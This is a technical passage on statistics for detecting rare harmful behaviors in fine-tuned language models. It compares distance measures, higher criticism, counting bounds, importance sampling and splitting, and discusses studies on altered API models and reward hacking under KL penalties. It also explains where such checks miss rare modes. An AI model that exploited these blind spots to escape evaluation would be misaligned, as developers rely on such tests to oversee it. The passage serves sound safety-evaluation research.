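KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. It averages over outputs from the first model named, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which puts the new model first, gives more weight to modes that grew, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which puts the old model first, gives more weight to modes that shrank. To estimate either one, a tester samples from the first model and computes each sample's probability under both models. If the new model can produce an output that was impossible before, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite. This can happen when sampling software discards unlikely tokens.

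**Rényi divergence** raises the ratios to a power before averaging them:

$$D_\alpha(Q\|P)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

The order $\alpha$ is a number above 1 here. As it approaches 1, the result approaches KL divergence. As it grows, the largest ratios count for more, and in the limit only the single largest one matters. That limit is the **max-divergence**:

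$$D_\infty(Q\|P)=\log\max_y\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

Both need the same access to probabilities as KL divergence.

**Wasserstein distance** depends on how different the outputs are. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min\,\mathbb{E}\,[d(Y,Y')]$$

Here $Y$ is an old output, $Y'$ is a new one, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. To estimate the Wasserstein distance, a tester needs samples and a distance $d$ between outputs. For a robot, $d$ could be in centimeters. In the earlier obstacle example, where a robot started to drive straight ahead one time in ten, the mean action didn't change, but the Wasserstein distance was 0.1 because a tenth of the probability moved one unit. For text, someone has to choose a distance, and it should be large between "take the pills" and "don't take the pills".

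**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, uses a kernel $k$, a function that gives a high number to similar outputs. It compares the similarity within each set of outputs with the similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(Y_1,Y_2)+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y'_1,Y'_2)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')$$

A tester can estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two models with only samples of their outputs and a kernel. The kernel in effect turns each output into a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two models' average features. (Some researchers use the unsquared distance.) The MMD is therefore still a comparison of averages, although it can use thousands of features instead of one.

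### A behavior that becomes a thousand times more common

Suppose the probability of a dangerous output rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, and all the other outputs keep their relative proportions. The table compares this change with its reverse and with a harmless change, in which a model that greeted users with "Hi" half the time now does so 60% of the time. For the Wasserstein distance, the two kinds of output in each comparison are one unit apart. The MMD kernel is 1 for two outputs of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

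| Distance | Danger rises | Danger falls | Greeting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | 0.0059 | 0.0010 | 0.020 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.020 |
| Wasserstein | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| MMD | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |
| Rényi, order 2, $D_2(Q\|P)$ | 0.69 | 0.0010 | 0.039 |
| Max-divergence, $D_\infty(Q\|P)$ | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 0.18 |

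Total variation, Wasserstein distance, MMD and both directions of KL are larger for the new greeting than for the dangerous change. Only the Rényi divergence and the max-divergence are larger for the dangerous change.

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is so small because it is an average of log-ratios in which the dangerous output has a weight of only one thousandth. That output's log-ratio is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, so it contributes 0.0069. The ordinary outputs became very slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.0010.

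The second column shows that the divergences of $Q$ from $P$ stay small when a rare mode disappears. To detect such a loss, such as a robot policy losing a backup route, a tester has to compute the divergences of $P$ from $Q$ instead.

The max-divergence doesn't account for how common an output is, so a meaningless string whose probability rises from one in a quadrillion to one in a trillion also has a log-ratio of 6.9. One remedy is to ignore outputs whose new probability is below some floor, such as one in ten million.

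These numbers are also hard to estimate from samples. With 100 samples from the new model, there is a 90% chance that none is dangerous, and with 1,000 samples the chance is still 37%. When none is dangerous, every log-ratio in the sample is −0.001. The estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is then slightly negative, although the true value can't be, and the estimate of the max-divergence is −0.001 instead of 6.9. A tester can use samples to put a lower bound on the max-divergence but not an upper bound, because an output that never came up might have a larger ratio.

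The software can calculate every next-token ratio exactly, as in Diff Mining, but only at positions in the texts the tester chose.

### What a small distance can rule out

A developer may want a guarantee instead of a warning. If the measured distance is small, how common could a rare behavior have become? The next table takes the distances from the dangerous change above and gives the highest rate that each one allows:

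| Distance measured | If the behavior was 1 in a million | If it was 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ of 0.0059 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| $D_2(Q\|P)$ of 0.69 | about 1 in 700 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| $D_\infty(Q\|P)$ of 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

For the rarer behavior, total variation gives no better guarantee, and KL gives one only twice as strong. The max-divergence limits the increase to a factor of 1,000 no matter how rare the behavior was. The Rényi figures come from this inequality, which holds for any event $A$:

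$$Q(A)\le\bigl(e^{D_\alpha(Q\|P)}\,P(A)\bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

This bound is a special case of one that Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) take from earlier work and extend in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*. (They divide the Rényi divergence by $\alpha$, so their values are smaller.) One of their applications is a model of battery failures fitted to only 124 batteries, with almost no data on very early failures. They explain that KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio, which is enough to bound ordinary averages. A useful bound on rare events must also limit how often the log-ratio is very large, and Rényi divergences do this.

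A seemingly small KL divergence can allow a large increase in a rare behavior. At 0.1 nats, a one-in-a-million behavior could have risen to about 1.2% of outputs.

A change with a large KL value can also be fairly harmless. In best-of-$n$ sampling, software draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves upper limits on how far this can move the output distribution. For $n=16$, the limits are 1.84 nats for KL and 0.78 for total variation, hundreds of times the values for the dangerous change. But the software can pick only from the 16 answers it drew, so no answer can become more than 16 times as likely. A harmful answer with a one-in-a-million probability would rise to at most 16 in a million.

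When developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, they often limit or penalize the KL divergence from the original model to keep training from changing the model too much. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) how this safeguard can fail if a few answers get enormous rewards.

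Suppose one answer in $t^3$ has a reward above $t$. The average reward is then 1.5, and one answer in $10^{18}$ has a reward above a million. If training moves 0.01% of the probability to those rare answers, the average reward rises above 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 23, so a limit on Rényi divergence would have prevented this shift. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that such a limit also caps the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

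In their experiments, training with a Rényi penalty reduced this kind of exploitation compared with a KL penalty. However, they created the extreme rewards themselves, by stretching the reward scores or attacking the reward model, because common open reward models seemed to give few extreme scores on ordinary prompts. The experiments therefore show that the failure is possible but don't establish that it is common.

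### Why coarse categories give only a lower bound

A tester can't list every possible text, but can sort texts into categories such as "dangerous" and "harmless" and compare the categories' probabilities. The data-processing inequality describes what this does to the distance. If $T$ is any rule for sorting or relabeling outputs, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(T(Q)\,\|\,T(P)\bigr)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

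The same holds for total variation, Rényi divergence and max-divergence. Sorting outputs can lose information about which model produced them, but can't add any. In the dangerous example it loses none, because all the dangerous outputs became more likely by one factor and all the harmless outputs became less likely by another.

Sorting outputs into categories usually loses information. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 1,000 harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning, but its answers used to be vague and now contain working instructions. If the categories are "complied" and "refused", the two distributions over categories are identical, so every distance between them is zero. A small distance between category distributions therefore doesn't prove that the model stayed the same, although a large one does prove that it changed.

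The inequality also covers randomized rules, as Mroueh points out, so it applies to a judge that makes random mistakes. Take the earlier judge that catches every dangerous output but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. When the true rate rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the share of flagged outputs rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Computed from the judge's flags, the total variation distance is still about 0.001, but the largest log-ratio falls from 6.9 to 0.69, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ falls from 0.0059 to 0.0004. The distances that best register rare modes are therefore the ones that a judge's false alarms reduce most.

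A classifier trained to tell two models apart is also a sorting rule, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell four language models from versions compressed to 8-bit numbers. The classifiers scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.96. For the dangerous change, even a perfect classifier would be right only 50.05% of the time.

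Wasserstein distance and MMD don't always follow this rule. If a tester replaces texts with categories and defines new distances between the categories, either measure can increase or decrease.

### How the worst case can move when the distance hardly does

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove that neither KL divergence nor Wasserstein distance can limit a model's worst case at every scale.

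Their result concerns risk scores, which measure how close a model comes to failing on each prompt. They compare the scores on the prompts used for testing with the scores on the prompts the model receives in deployment. The one-in-$N$ quantile is the score that one prompt in $N$ exceeds. For any gap $D$, however large, and any limit on the two distances, however small, they can find two distributions that stay within the limit but whose one-in-$N$ quantiles differ by at least $D$, as long as $N$ is large enough. (Without a subscript, $D$ is just a number on the risk scale.)

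The proof constructs the two distributions:

1. On the test prompts, the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$. The one-in-$N$ quantile is therefore $\log N$.
2. In deployment, a share $2/N$ of the prompts belongs to a new, riskier kind. Their scores have the same distribution, but shifted up by $c=\log N+D$.
3. All of the new prompts score above $c$, so more than one prompt in $N$ does. The one-in-$N$ quantile in deployment is therefore at least $\log N+D$.
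4. To turn one distribution into the other, it is enough to move a share $2/N$ by a distance $c$. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at most $2(\log N+D)/N$.
5. Below $c$, scores are slightly less likely in deployment, which can only lower the KL divergence. Above $c$, they are more likely by a factor of at most $1+2e^D$, and at most $3/N$ of the deployment prompts score that high. The KL divergence of deployment from testing is therefore at most $\frac{3}{N}\log(1+2e^D)$.

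Both limits shrink toward zero as $N$ grows, while the gap stays at least $D$.

With $N=1{,}000{,}000$ and $D=3$, the KL divergence is at most 0.000011 nats and the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.000034. The one-in-a-million score still rises from 13.8 to at least 16.8. About one in 20 million scores is above 16.8 on the test prompts, compared with about one in 490,000 in deployment.

The same proof works for any behavior that someone can score with a number, such as the harmfulness of a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. But the construction needs a different pair of distributions for each $N$, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it doesn't make every forecast fail at a fixed scale.

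They also describe two measures that do limit the gap. One is the largest ratio between the two distributions' chances of exceeding a high score. If high scores are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the one-in-$N$ score in deployment is no higher than the one-in-$\rho N$ score in testing. In the example, $\rho$ is about 41, so the worst prompt in a million in deployment would be about as bad as the worst in 41 million in testing. The other measure is a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses the longest move instead of the average one. If no part of the probability has to move more than 3 units, no quantile can rise by more than 3.

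Both measures depend on the part of the distribution where a tester has the least data, so using them requires knowing or assuming something about scores higher than any in the test.

### Comparing samples without naming a behavior

MMD is much less sensitive to rare modes, but it works with samples alone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used it to check whether companies that sell access to open models run the published versions. A company might compress a model to save money, or add a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues object that the usual checks, short-answer benchmarks run with greedy decoding, test only whether the most likely tokens match.

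Their kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The test computes the MMD between samples from the company and samples from the published model. To check whether the result could be due to chance, a tester can pool the two sets, split them at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split.

The simulations used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of 10 samples per prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model in about three quarters of attempts. A simpler kernel that only checks whether texts are identical did worse, because a small sample of long texts may contain no duplicates. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions, which is consistent with the tiny differences Wu and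 Xu measured between those formats.

It could also detect fine-tuning. After a single pass through 1,000 training examples, it identified the fine-tuned model more than half the time. This worked even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning had changed the model's behavior well outside the subject of the training data.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed significantly from Meta's published versions, including every service from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers seemed less varied. In the three samples printed in the paper, it gave the same publisher and year for a book every time, while the original model gave different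 details or none. These results show that a small sample can reveal a change that affects most answers.

With this kernel, the MMD can miss changes in how tokens are combined, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a model used to answer "add salt" or "skip bleach" equally often, and now answers "add bleach" or "skip salt" equally often. Each word is as common as before in its position, so the MMD is exactly zero.

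Rare modes are a harder problem. If a new mode with distribution $S$ takes a share $e$ of the probability, the average features move in proportion to $e$, just as a mean action does. MMD squares this distance:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,S)$$

If a tenth of the outputs come from the new mode, the squared MMD is a hundredth of what it would be if all of them did. If 1 in 1,000 come from it, the squared MMD is a millionth of that value.

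Cai and colleagues tested this kind of dilution by mixing answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version of it, to simulate a dishonest company that sends some requests to a cheaper model. In this experiment they use $p$ for the share of altered answers, although elsewhere in the paper it means the share from the genuine model. When 20% of the answers were altered, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. This is unsurprising, since by the formula the MMD at $e=0.2$ is only 4% of its full value.

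For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found power of less than 20%, and usually about 5%, even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported much higher power. One possible reason is that Cai and colleagues used the shuffling method, which can be less powerful than comparing against fresh samples from the original model.

The test would need far more samples to detect a rare mode. Chance variation in the MMD shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so keeping the same power takes $1/e^2$ times as many. If 250 samples are enough when every answer is altered, a 1 in 1,000 mode would need, by a rough calculation, about 250 million. A dangerous answer probably differs from an ordinary one much more than a compressed model's text differs from the original model's. But even if the difference were 100 times as large, the test would need 2.5 million samples.

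Counting takes far fewer samples if the tester knows what to look for. As in the earlier jamming example, about 3,000 samples are enough to detect a behavior that occurs 1 time in 1,000. If its rate were still 1 in a million, the chance of seeing it in those samples would be 0.3%, so a single confirmed example would be strong evidence that the rate had risen.

### When only a few prompts change

Sometimes a model's behavior changes only on rare prompts. Suppose a tester compares the model's behavior on 10,000 prompts before and after fine-tuning and gives each prompt a z-score, which is the change divided by its standard error. If nothing has changed, the scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the scores of 25 prompts by 4 on average and doesn't affect the others.

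The mean score rises by $25\times4/10{,}000=0.01$. The standard error of the mean is also 0.01, so a test on the mean will usually miss the change. The tester could instead count the scores above 3. Without the change, about 13 or 14 of the 10,000 prompts should score that high, give or take about 4. With the 25 changed prompts, about 34 should, and a count that high is very unlikely to occur by chance.

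The statisticians David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out when this is possible in a 2004 paper, *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. They assumed that a share $n^{-\beta}$ of $n$ independent scores rises by $\sqrt{2r\log n}$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer changed scores, and a larger $r$ means bigger changes. The shift in the mean, measured in standard errors, is

$$\sqrt n\cdot n^{-\beta}\sqrt{2r\log n}=n^{1/2-\beta}\sqrt{2r\log n}$$

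If $\beta$ is above 1/2, this goes to zero as $n$ grows, so a test on the mean fails however many scores there are. But another test can succeed if $r$ is above a boundary:

$$r>\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12 & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2 & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

Below the boundary, no test works reliably.

The successful test, higher criticism, checks many cutoffs instead of a single one like 3. It converts each score into a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high by chance, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then computes

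$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_i\frac{\sqrt n\,\bigl(i/n-p_{(i)}\bigr)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\bigl(1-p_{(i)}\bigr)}}$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, usually with $i$ limited to the smaller half of the list. At each cutoff, the formula compares the actual share of small p-values with the share expected by chance, measured in standard errors. The tester doesn't need to know in advance how many prompts changed or by how much.

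In the example, $\beta$ is 0.65, and the boundary corresponds to a rise of about 1.7 in the changed prompts' scores. This figure is only a guide, because the theory is exact only for very large $n$. A test that uses only the highest score also works when the changes are large, but for $\beta$ below 3/4 it needs larger changes than higher criticism does.

Higher criticism suits model A from the earlier comparison, where a few prompts account for all the misbehavior. In model B, every prompt has the same tiny rate, so no prompt stands out, and adding up the counts over all prompts works better. Higher criticism also depends on accurate p-values for extreme scores. If each prompt has only 100 samples and the behavior is rare, most counts are zero, and the tester should calculate the p-values from the counts instead of assuming a bell curve. The method assumes that the scores are independent,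 which is false when some prompts are near copies of each other.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of distance depends mostly on whether the tester has the models' probabilities and knows which behavior to look for. The table covers both situations. Mode coverage is another option for robots with a short list of known modes.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
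| Total variation | Any change that moves a lot of probability | Large relative changes in rare modes | Exact for next tokens; for long texts, a classifier gives a lower bound |
| KL divergence | Broad changes; growing modes in one direction, shrinking modes in the other | Rare modes, unless the value is tiny and the estimate is precise | Samples from one model and probabilities from both |
| Rényi and max-divergence | Rare modes that became many times more common | Shrinking modes, unless computed in reverse; max-divergence also flags trivial outputs | Probabilities from both models; samples can't show that the value is small |
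| Wasserstein distance | Outputs that moved far, even if the mean didn't | Rare modes, unless they are extremely far away | Samples and a meaningful distance between outputs |
| MMD | Unknown changes that affect many outputs | Rare modes, and changes the kernel can't distinguish | Samples only, but 100 times as many for a mode a tenth as common |
| Higher criticism | Clear changes on a small share of prompts | Tiny changes spread over all prompts | Repeated samples from both models on thousands of prompts |
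| Count of a named behavior | A change in that behavior's rate, with a confidence interval | Every behavior that nobody named | About 3,000 samples to see a 1 in 1,000 behavior, plus a reliable judge |

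## How many samples does it take to measure a rare behavior?

Counting works for any behavior that a judge can recognize, but rarer behaviors take proportionally more samples. Newer methods can need far fewer samples, but their estimates can be badly wrong without looking wrong. Researchers have checked these methods mostly on small models or on rates that counting could also have measured.

### What counting can rule out

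Suppose a tester samples $n$ answers to a prompt and none of them shows the behavior. As with the robot runs earlier, the tester can rule out any rate $p$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is below 5%. In general, this gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a behavior occurs less than once in a million samples, a tester therefore needs about three million samples without it.

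If $k$ of the $n$ answers show the behavior, the exact bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer such answers would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_{\max}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\max})^{n-i}=0.05$$

When each answer either leaks or doesn't, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper confidence bound on the leak rate. With 1,024 samples and no leaks, the bound is 0.29%. A single leak raises it to 0.46%.

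For leaks scored on a scale from 0 to 1, they use a more general bound, based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. If $F_n(x)$ is the share of sampled answers that score $x$ or less, then with confidence $1-\alpha$

$$\Pr(X>x)\le 1-F_n(x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for every threshold $x$ at once. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.8%, so the bound can't fall below 3.8% even if no answer leaks anything. Getting the DKW bound down to 0.1% takes 1.5 million samples, compared with 3,000 for the exact bound.

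A tester who cares about only a few thresholds can avoid most of this loss of precision by choosing them in advance and using the exact bound for each. With ten thresholds and no leaks in 1,024 samples, setting each bound at 99.5% confidence gives an upper bound of 0.52%, and all ten bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

A few observed cases still leave a wide range of possible rates. Seeing one harmful answer in 10,000 samples is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and seeing ten is consistent with about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 550. The relative standard error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so measuring a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 observed cases of the behavior.

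### How many samples it takes to detect a change

Comparing two models takes more samples, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

samples. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Change in rate | Samples per model |
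|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,700 |

The estimate in the last row is rougher than the others because the first model would produce only about one case. That row also shows that a tenfold increase in a very rare behavior can be easier to detect than a doubling of a more common one.

If a developer already knows the old rate precisely from a much larger sample, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes only about 9,900 samples from the new model. But checking 20 behaviors instead of one nearly doubles the number of samples needed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

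### Why samples from a few prompts count for less

These formulas assume independent samples. That assumption holds for repeated answers to one prompt if the tester only wants the rate for that prompt. But if the tester wants an average over many possible prompts, 100 answers to one prompt are less informative than one answer to each of 100 prompts.

With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the effective number of samples is

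$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the variance of the elicitation probability across prompts, divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability. $\rho$ is 0 if every prompt has the same probability, and 1 if each prompt either always or never triggers the behavior.

Suppose 1% of prompts trigger a behavior in 10% of answers, and the other prompts never trigger it. The average rate is then 0.1%, and $\rho$, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is about 0.1. If a tester samples 100 answers to each of 235 prompts, the resulting 23,500 answers estimate the average rate about as precisely as 2,200 independent answers would. There is also a 9% chance that none of the 235 prompts can trigger the behavior.

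Real prompts can differ by much more than this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. In a test of 100 of the requests, with 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the most harmful rewordings. These results show that one wording reveals little about another, but not that rewording usually increases harm, because they compare each original with the worst of its 25 rewordings.

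Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning helps, because differences between prompts partly cancel out. The tester still needs enough prompts to include the kinds that fine-tuning affected.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling requires fewer samples because it draws them from a proposal, a variant of the tested model that shows the behavior more often. The tester then corrects for the difference between the two models.

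For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the tested model and $g(y)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The rate in the tested model is

$$p=\sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y g(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}\,h(y)$$

The second sum is an average over the proposal's outputs, so a tester can estimate it from $n$ samples of the proposal:

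$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{g(y)}$$

The weight $w$ reduces the influence of outputs that the proposal produces too often. Computing it requires each output's probability under both models, so the method doesn't work for a model that returns only text. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

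Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 samples, while the proposal complies half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the model, each has a weight of 1/5,000. A batch of 500 samples from the proposal would contain about 250 harmful answers, so the estimated rate would be 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error would be 4.5% of the rate. Counting harmful answers in the model's own samples would take about five million samples to be that precise.

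Real weights are less even because the weight of a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' token probabilities differ by 2% on each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 50.

### Choosing a proposal

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the tested model does:

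$$g^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,h(y)}{p}$$

Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can sample from this distribution efficiently, because that would require already knowing where all the harmful outputs are.

Angell and colleagues instead prepared a family of variants and looked for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal, $\mathrm{KL}(g^*\|g)$. A stronger variant shows the behavior more often but differs more from the tested model, which can make the weights uneven. They ran a trial batch on a tenth of the requests to choose one variant for each model, then used that variant for all the requests.

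They tested the method on the five models and 313 harmful requests from the 10,000-sample experiment described earlier. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples were close to the rates they had counted in 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, on sets of 20 leading questions. Its advantage over counting was larger for rarer behaviors.

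The check has two weaknesses. A counted rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from a single flagged answer, so it is a very imprecise reference for any one request. The comparison also excluded every request with no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, or 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. The method also gives estimates for such requests, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, but counting can't confirm them.

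Judge errors can also affect this estimate more than they affect a simple count. In the example above, the proposal refuses half the time and the tested model almost always refuses, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 samples, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, to about 40 times the true rate.

### When the proposal misses a harmful mode

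The most serious problem occurs when the proposal distribution seldom produces a harmful mode. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers of two kinds. Kind A appears once in 100,000 samples and kind B nine times in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The proposal gives kind A half the time but kind B only once in 10,000 samples. In a batch of 500 proposal samples, there are two likely results:

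- With 95% probability, the batch contains no B answers. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low.
- In most of the remaining batches, there is one B answer, with a weight of 0.9. The estimate is then about 0.18%, which is 18 times too high.

The estimate is correct on average over many batches, but a tester usually has only one. In the more likely case, the estimate also looks precise because the batch contains about 250 harmful answers with equal weights. Testers often check the weights by computing an effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, over the harmful answers. Here it would be about 250, the highest possible value, because the calculation leaves out the answers that never came up. The same problem occurred in the earlier coding task, where the importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of the true failure rate.

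Mixing in the tested model helps only partly. If a tenth of sampled answers come from the tested model, no weight can exceed 10, but kind B is still too rare to appear in most batches. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at each token, which ensures the proposal can produce anything the tested model can. But with an even mix, the limit on the weight doubles with every token and reaches about a million after 20 tokens.

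Yang and colleagues automatically search for a better proposal. They reward variants for showing the behavior, penalize them for differing too much from the tested model, and adjust the penalty when the weights become uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, choosing events whose true probabilities they could estimate independently.

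For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, including the work of finding the proposal. Each event depended on whether particular tokens appeared in the output. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is close enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million but not to detect a doubling.

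### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A response longer than 20,000 tokens, for instance, must first pass 1,000 tokens and then 5,000. If each event $E_k$ includes the next, and $E_m$ is the rare event itself, then

$$\Pr(E_m)=\Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)\cdots\Pr(E_m\mid E_{m-1})$$

A one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given that the previous steps were completed. At each step, the software keeps the samples that got furthest, makes new variations of them, and measures how many get past the next threshold. With 1,000 independent samples per step, or 6,000 in total, the final estimate would have a relative standard error of about 23%. Counting how often the event occurs in ordinary samples would require about 18 million samples for the same precision. The actual reduction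 in samples is smaller because variations of the same sample resemble each other.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to text as the model writes it. At several points, the software pauses unfinished answers and sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies answers in small groups that seem more likely to become harmful and drops some from large, ordinary groups.

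Suppose one of 100 unfinished answers looks promising. Each answer starts with a weight of 1/100. The software makes 50 copies of the promising answer, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keeps 50 answers drawn from the other 99, each with a weight of 0.0198. The weights still add to 1. If five of the 50 copies become harmful and no other answer does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0002, or 0.1%.

All the tokens come from the tested model, so the method doesn't need a proposal. The estimate is correct on average however the software sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of sorting on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which wrote toxic text about once in 80,000 samples. Sorting first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was up to 2.2 times as efficient as counting. Sorting by the toxicity score alone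 was 0.38 times as efficient as counting, and random sorting was 0.18 times as efficient.

Splitting also requires answers to progress gradually toward the rare event. In the earlier example, a model starts with "Sure" in one answer out of 1,000 and then usually complies. The software has no unfinished answer to copy before that first token, so it still needs to start about 1,000 answers to see "Sure" once.

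### Does either method beat counting on harmful requests?

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Angell and colleagues' importance sampler on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Each run used 1,024 samples, and the table shows the average of five runs. The last column is a calculation of how far off ordinary counting would typically be with the same number of samples.

| Category of request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble | Standard error of counting |
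|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 0.22 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 0.27 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.07 points |

The weighted ensemble was more accurate than importance sampling in all three categories. But counting would probably have been better than both in the first two and about as good as the weighted ensemble in the third. These behaviors are common enough to appear in 1,024 ordinary samples, so there was little to gain from a more complicated method.

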